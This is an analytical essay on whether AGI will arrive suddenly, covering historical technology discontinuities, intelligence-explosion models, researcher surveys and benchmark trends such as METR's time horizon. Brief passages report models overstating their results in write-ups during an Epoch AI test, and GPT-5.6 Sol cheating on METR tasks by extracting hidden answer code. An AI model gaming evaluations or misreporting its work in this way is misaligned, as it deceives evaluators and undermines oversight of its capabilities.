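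Jumps ahead of a trend are hard to measure for AI because intelligence has no natural unit. *General capability*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, shows that the same series of models can seem to improve steadily on one scale and explosively on another. Measuring a jump in years instead of points does not solve the problem, since changing the scale can also change which trend seems obvious to extrapolate.

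Another critic proposed asking whether an advance was sudden for the people it affected. European ships grew larger over centuries, but the Aztecs did not experience that growth as gradual. Smooth progress in AI laboratories could similarly have a sudden social effect on people who hadn't been following it.

### Arguments that AGI is a special case

A low rate of past jumps would matter little if there were good reasons to expect one with AGI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by AI Impacts in 2018, collects eleven arguments for expecting such a jump and responds to each.

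Several of the arguments for a sudden jump start from the human brain. People differ only slightly from other apes in evolutionary terms but have been vastly more successful, so perhaps a small improvement near the human level makes an enormous difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as physics. Engineers who aim directly at those skills will probably build machines somewhat worse than people before they build better ones. It is also unclear how much of our success comes from individual intelligence and how much from language, which lets people share what they learn. A related argument is that larger brains bring disproportionate gains, so more computing power might do the same for AI. But if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would be using a lot of it before they got close to AGI.

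Others think that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, and that AI will leap ahead when somebody finds it. AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare.

Software is also easy to copy, so the first AGI might become millions of AGIs within days. But copying software rarely causes a jump, because each new program, such as a music player, replaces one that was nearly as good. AI Impacts doubts that copying could cause a jump, though it would greatly amplify one that had already happened.

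Progress might also jump because machines' skills are uneven. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at some things, such as noticing bicycles. Cyclists' safety might then improve abruptly when such cars become common. AI Impacts gives two replies. New technologies replace old ones all the time, so if this often caused large jumps, there would be more of them. People can also usually adopt a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers already do when they let a computer find the route. AI Impacts concedes that human drivers can't borrow some strengths, such as a computer's reaction speed.

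The first of these replies looks weaker now than it did in 2018. Planes and missiles, two of the ten events in the finished study, both jumped ahead in this way. They improved for years in one respect while a shortcoming in another kept them from competing. The second reply is better, because an AI that can do half of an accountant's work is useful to the accountant, whereas a plane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it. Jumps of this kind are most likely in jobs where partial help is worth little.

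Some people expect a jump in value instead of ability, because a machine slightly better than a human worker may be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 meters per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would hardly change, even though bullet speed had jumped. Human workers also differ widely in skill, and a machine will overtake them at different tasks at different times.

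Another argument is that a new kind of technology can start out with a high level of some quality, as the first plane was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts replies that if that quality mattered, people would already have been pursuing it by other means. An AGI that suddenly transformed the economy, for example, would also cause a jump in something older and broader, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

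AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, was a discontinuity, but thought one case among so many areas of AI would prove little. It was also unconvinced that AI improving AI would cause something like a jump, since feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. It said quantitative models could change its mind.

The AI Impacts page concludes that none of the arguments justify expecting a large discontinuity in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but that the question remains open because many thoughtful people disagree. Its replies to the arguments mostly hold up, but the base rate needs revising. When AI Impacts wrote the page, it had verified about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The finished study attributes 88 such discontinuities to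 63 events. Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common".

### From ships and bombs to AI

The historical case against a sudden AGI has four steps:

1. Large jumps are rare in technology.
2. AI is similar enough to other technologies for their history to be a guide.
3. If AI does jump, it probably won't do so just as it reaches human level.
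4. Without a jump, AGI will arrive gradually.

There is decent evidence that jumps are rare. AI Impacts and Sempere both relied heavily on judgment, but their findings are consistent with a chance of around one in ten that a technology will ever make a large, robust jump. A jump in AI is therefore unlikely, though the chance is far too high to rule it out.

In 2021, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed at length online whether AI is similar enough to past technologies for their base rate to apply. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was willing to start from a chance of about 5 percent that AI would jump ahead of its trend, and to revise it if he learned something special about AI. Rob Bensinger, who was closer to Yudkowsky's view, said that "the base rate just goes out the window" for a technology like general intelligence, which he thought was already known to be special because humans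 had used it to take over the world.

Shah answered that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. If AGI turned out to be ordinary AI on a larger scale, he thought, there would be no more reason to expect a jump at the human level than there was when bridges first exceeded ten meters. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took a middle position. He agreed that steam engines reveal little about how minds work, but thought history could still show how rarely people have great insights and how often they exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies.

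Events so far fit Shah's position better. The systems that people now debate as possible AGI developed from the language models of 2021, and none of them needed a discovery comparable to nuclear fission. This doesn't refute Bensinger, since a different kind of AI might still appear. Paul Christiano added that AI's own history is a closer comparison than bridges or ships, and predicted that AI progress would become less jumpy as the field grew. With more researchers and money, fewer large improvements should remain undiscovered.

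Commenting on Sempere's review, Shah accepted a 24 percent chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a technology's history, but argued that the chance of one right at human level must be much lower. That argument would hold for small jumps but is weaker for large ones, which cover a wide range of ability and so are more likely to include any given level. This is why Grace's estimate for a given level of progress, 14 percent, is so much higher than her estimate for a given year.

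The last step fails because a fast takeoff doesn't require a jump, as the earlier example of yearly doubling showed. Even an abrupt leap may not count as one, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI progresses quickly. If some ability of AI doubles every year, a sudden 500-fold improvement is worth just under nine years, short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. In the discussion of Sempere's review, one participant imagined a secret government project that spent $1 trillion on AI at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. The computing power behind leading AI systems was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would have been less than four years ahead of the trend.

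## Whether AI improving AI would make the transition sudden

In 2018, AI Impacts doubted that AI improving AI would cause anything like a jump, though it said quantitative models could change its mind. Economists and AI researchers have since built several, but these are mostly about a fast takeoff, which can happen without a jump.

### The argument for a fast takeoff

Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open question about returns on investment. If an AI works on improving AI, how much more work can the improved AI do? The argument for a fast takeoff has four premises:

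1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does this research faster, or does more of it on the same chips.
3. The extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds progress back.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a machine's intelligence rises is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, that effort grows with its intelligence, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows at least as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

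The second premise is stronger than it may seem, because a company that has one AI researcher can run many copies of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

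The third premise is harder to establish. Yudkowsky supports it with human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence, since we can infer little from the pace of evolution about how soon engineers will run out of ways to improve software. He also points out that people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. That is a good reason to doubt that ordinary economic growth is a guide to AI.

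Yudkowsky also describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to *k* new ones. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team let *k* reach 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer this as evidence about AI, but it illustrates that the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round produces.

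### Hanson's many small advances

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book. Hanson thought progress comes from many small advances by many people and firms that learn from one another, so no single project would leave the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky later summarized a view that he attributed roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed the summary. In this view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. The first AIs able to replace human workers will be expensive and do a small part of the work. As they get cheaper, they will do more of it, and growth will gradually speed up.

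Hanson expected a gradual process, but one that would end with the world economy doubling every one to twelve months. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about whether the world would change quickly than about whether a single machine or team would cause the change.

Events since 2008 favor Hanson on this point, though not decisively. Several companies have models of similar ability, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones. But a lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. If AI research became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current pace.

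### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* is probably the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about the years before AGI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects weaker AI to have "radically transformed the world" by the time anyone builds a powerful AGI. He thinks that before AI can double the world economy in a year, slightly worse AI should be able to make it grow by half in a year, probably years earlier.

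He turned this into a test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. In his scenario it would double in four years, which takes growth of 19 percent a year, and then grow even faster. On Bostrom's scale, this would probably be a moderate takeoff.

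For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for a similar break on a longer timescale, in which output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One near miss came after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200. Kokotajlo did not count it because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 and had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. A recovery from a disaster can therefore look a little like a takeoff in these figures.

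Christiano's test is also closer to the fourth sense of "event" (a sudden social effect) than to the third (a fast takeoff in what AI can do). If AI became superhuman within three months but firms took ten years to make full use of it, world output could still meet the test for a slow takeoff. Chan and colleagues think such a delay is possible, because even a superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

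### A model with one number

Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, have developed a simple model of the feedback loop. In the model, AI does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed, so progress has to come from software efficiency, or how much useful work AI can do on a given chip. The crucial number is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

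To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But if research effort grows in step with efficiency, the AIs also do twice as much research per month after each doubling. The time from one doubling to the next therefore changes by

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

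The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months |

If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research, which Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle". If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. At *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to just under 41 months however many doublings there are, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite within three and a half years.

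There are limits to how much software can improve, so in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden add three more parameters: how far software is from those limits, how much research speeds up at the start, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

Research gets harder because people can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

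Published estimates of *r* are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research in 2025 and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which is a rough substitute for data on what companies did.

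The estimates may also be biased in either direction. Computing power grew enormously over the years they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make *r* too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

Chan and colleagues use the averages from this work to work out when progress would be ten times as fast as now, so that a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that this would happen about 17 months after full automation.

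The averages in their calculation imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their joint output by about 2.6, which is odd because the same paper lists duplicated work as one of the things that will slow AI research down. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled their output, the formula above would give about 23 months with the same *r* of about 1.4. That is still very fast, but it requires about twelve doublings of efficiency, a 4,000-fold improvement, instead of the eight or nine in their version. The more doublings are required, the more likely software is to reach its limits before completing them.

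### Chips, people and waiting

The model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If their number doubles and the stock of chips stays the same, each has half as many for experiments. This limit is significant because, by one estimate, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

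Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind.

Whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends on how large experiments have to be. If a company uses more efficient software to train a more powerful model, and a useful test has to be a fixed fraction of that model's size, the test grows with the model and uses up the computing power saved. Chan and colleagues report that in this case the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Some ideas need large tests. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. But researchers can already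 predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly, with people doing the last tenth at their old speed, research would become at most ten times faster. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

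In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to cause "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, training costs fall by almost half and then stop falling. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

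Finally, every round of improvement takes time. A major training run can last three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

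Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero. A minimum training time therefore rules out a literal singularity. If each round takes at least three months, for example, there can be no more than four a year, so total growth stays finite. Takeoff could still be fast, and progress could even outpace any exponential, since each round might bring a bigger improvement than the last. A minimum training time might even make the change look more abrupt, because progress would come in a few large steps between one model and the next.

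### What AI researchers think of the argument

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways, with about 300 people answering each question. One question asked how likely an argument for such an explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster".

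The second question was about the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within 2 years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The third was about the chance that, after the same intervals, AI would be vastly better than people at all professions. Grace and colleagues give these median answers:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
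| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical researcher thought a fast takeoff unlikely but plausible, and expected technological progress to speed up dramatically within three decades of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers' answers about what would follow HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though their forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

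The second and third questions could miss an intelligence explosion because they cover only the period after HLMI. HLMI includes every task, even physical ones such as wiring a house. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other work, since nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. Most of the acceleration might then come before HLMI, and a respondent who expected this could reasonably give a low probability of a further tenfold speed-up afterwards.

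### How much AI research AI does now

AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading labs now "code entirely through AI systems". According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

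AI has been much less successful at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human technique. They already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent methods.

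This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace the people who come up with new methods, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI tested only one technique, and it picked one that had succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. A company can also run thousands of attempts and keep the best.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency once, which corresponds to *r* = 1. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

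The actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models released more than a year apart, whose scores differ by 16 points. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

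At 9 percent per point, each doubling of efficiency increases research effort by only about half, instead of doubling it. If a company stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last. AI progress was therefore not yet sustaining itself. The true figure was probably below 9 percent, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest figure could be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

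More recent evidence is mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in a November report from the evaluation group METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

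Forecasts of self-improving AI differ widely. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent, that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are not directly comparable, because an AI could build its successor without growth tripling if returns to research diminish too quickly (*r* below 1) or chips run short. The superforecasters' 8 percent is probably too low, given how badly they have underestimated recent progress.

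A self-sustaining acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely in the near term for tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than for messier work. AI could then become superhuman at designing algorithms while remaining mediocre at management or nursing. If AGI is defined as covering every occupation, it would arrive some time after the acceleration. But if the new algorithms also let AI learn unfamiliar jobs quickly, machines could meet the remaining definitions of AGI within months of one another, and people would have much less reason to argue about the date.

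### Smooth curves and fast takeoffs

Steady progress so far is not strong evidence against a fast takeoff. In the model with *r* = 2, growth is smooth throughout, and its early part looks much like ordinary exponential growth. The first doubling takes 12 months and the second 8.5, a difference that an observer could easily put down to chance or a good year. The next four doublings take 15 months in total.

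The transition could be sudden even if AI progress does not accelerate. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a blog post about Christiano's test, assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. The table extends this example. Human output stays at 100, AI output reaches 100 in year 4, and the columns differ only in how fast AI output grows.

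| Year | World output if AI output triples every year | World output if AI output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 101 |
| 3 | 133 | 110 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,100 |

If AI output triples every year, world output roughly doubles between years 0 and 4 and doubles again in year 5. With a little growth in human output, this just passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the takeoff is fast, because world output doubles within a single year, ending shortly after year 4, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, but in the second, someone watching only world output would see it rise by just 1 percent in the first two years.

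## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

Real AI progress can also look sudden or steady depending on what one measures. A measure can have any of three shapes over time:

- **A steady trend** is a straight line on whatever scale the measure uses. For something that grows exponentially the scale is logarithmic, so a constant doubling time counts as steady.
- **A jump** lifts the line all at once, after which progress continues at the old rate. AI Impacts' discontinuities are jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress.
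- **A change of slope** leaves no gap in the line, but progress is faster or slower from then on.

When a new model scores well above the previous trend, nobody can tell whether it marks a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend until several more models come out.

### Emergent abilities

The first big argument about jumps in language models was over whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract, but the version with 13 billion did much better.

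Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way the tests were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden gain became gradual. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

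Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. The table shows a model whose error rate per step halves with each new version. The last column gives the number of steps at which it would succeed half the time, which is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task | Steps at 50% success |
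|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27 |
| 98.75% | 78% | 55 |

A seemingly modest gain in success per step, from 80 to 95 percent, raises success on the whole task from about 1 percent to 36 percent. Meanwhile, the length of task the model can handle roughly doubles with every version.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that steady improvement can look like a jump, but not that every jump is an illusion. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, including school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. On the multiple-choice exams, the pattern remained when the researchers used scoring rules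 that give partial credit. So thresholds are probably real on at least some tests.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. A company that asks an AI to move its accounts to a new system doesn't benefit from 19 correct steps if the 20th deletes the records. The change from 1 percent to 36 percent is real for the people who depend on the result, even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

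### From beginner to champion

Another test of suddenness is how long AI takes to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, so machines might cross it almost at once. AI Impacts checked this against the history of particular tasks.

| Task | Range | Approximate years |
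|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to world champion | 49 |
| Go | Beginner to best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to top professional | 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialist to specialist | 10 |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

In most of these tasks, programs took decades to cross the human range. But each program did only one task, and progress depended on a small field with little funding, so the table is a poor guide to how fast today's general models will cross the range in other kinds of work.

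Recent crossings of human level have been much quicker than the one in chess, though in mathematics the process still took years. GPT-4 earned 4 points out of 10 in mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2023, well below a well-educated adult. Three and a half years later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no mathematician had been able to solve. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score rose from 24.5 percent to 72.6 percent during 2025, according to Epoch AI. People scored about 72 percent when the test's creators measured them.

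### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of general progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It uses human working time as a common unit for tasks of very different difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled programmers and researchers to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
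2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

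From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours and 20 minutes that November. Growth has sped up, although METR warns that its choice of tasks affects the exact rate.

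Two reanalyses test how reliable the bend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by no more than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

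In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether time horizons measure progress on a consistent scale. In his reanalysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the recent acceleration look more impressive. Each doubling took nearly six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the gains were mostly in the easier range, but less than four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when they were entirely in the harder range.

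Whether the trend changed again in 2026 is harder to judge, because METR's tasks were too easy to measure the newest models reliably. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would be no improvement on Opus 4.5. In May, METR began to warn that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 to November 2026 gives 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days and 91 hours with 89 days. All three are above 16 hours, so METR could not use its older tasks to distinguish a return to the long-run trend from a further acceleration.

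When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on tasks where people had to judge the work. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5's attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

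Naam (2026) thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own employees' work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. The gap in horizon length is large enough to matter to anyone who expects AI to replace workers soon. The slow growth is weaker evidence, because employees probably give better models harder and vaguer assignments, which would hide some of the improvement.

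### Many tests in one score

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 37 tests, so a quirk in one of them has little effect.

Epoch AI checked whether four measures of AI ability showed a steady trend, a jump or a change of slope. It found an acceleration in three of them around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies may not have trained their models for those limits. If so, the acceleration came from a particular kind of training and did not affect every ability.

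The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, with fairly straight lines before and after each change. If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up once, probably because of the same technique, and Anthropic did so a year after OpenAI. Someone who follows only the best model at any time might instead think that the field has sped up twice.

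Scores since then show little sign of another bend. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, about 13 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, a gain of 7.4 points in six months, or about 15 a year. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds tests, and a shift of two points would lower the later rate to 11 a year, still close to the earlier rate.

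### Paid projects that pass or fail

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen far more sharply. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, such as animations, architectural drawings and video games. A project counts as done only if human graders consider the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra.

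The pass mark may account for much of the apparent suddenness of the sixteenfold rise in a year, from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies across projects along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves toward the pass mark at a constant speed. The average piece of work would then start 1.96 standard deviations below the mark and end the year 0.22 below it. The pass rate would be about 8 percent after four months and 20 percent after eight. A year before the index began, it would have been around 0.01 percent, so an observer would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden rise.

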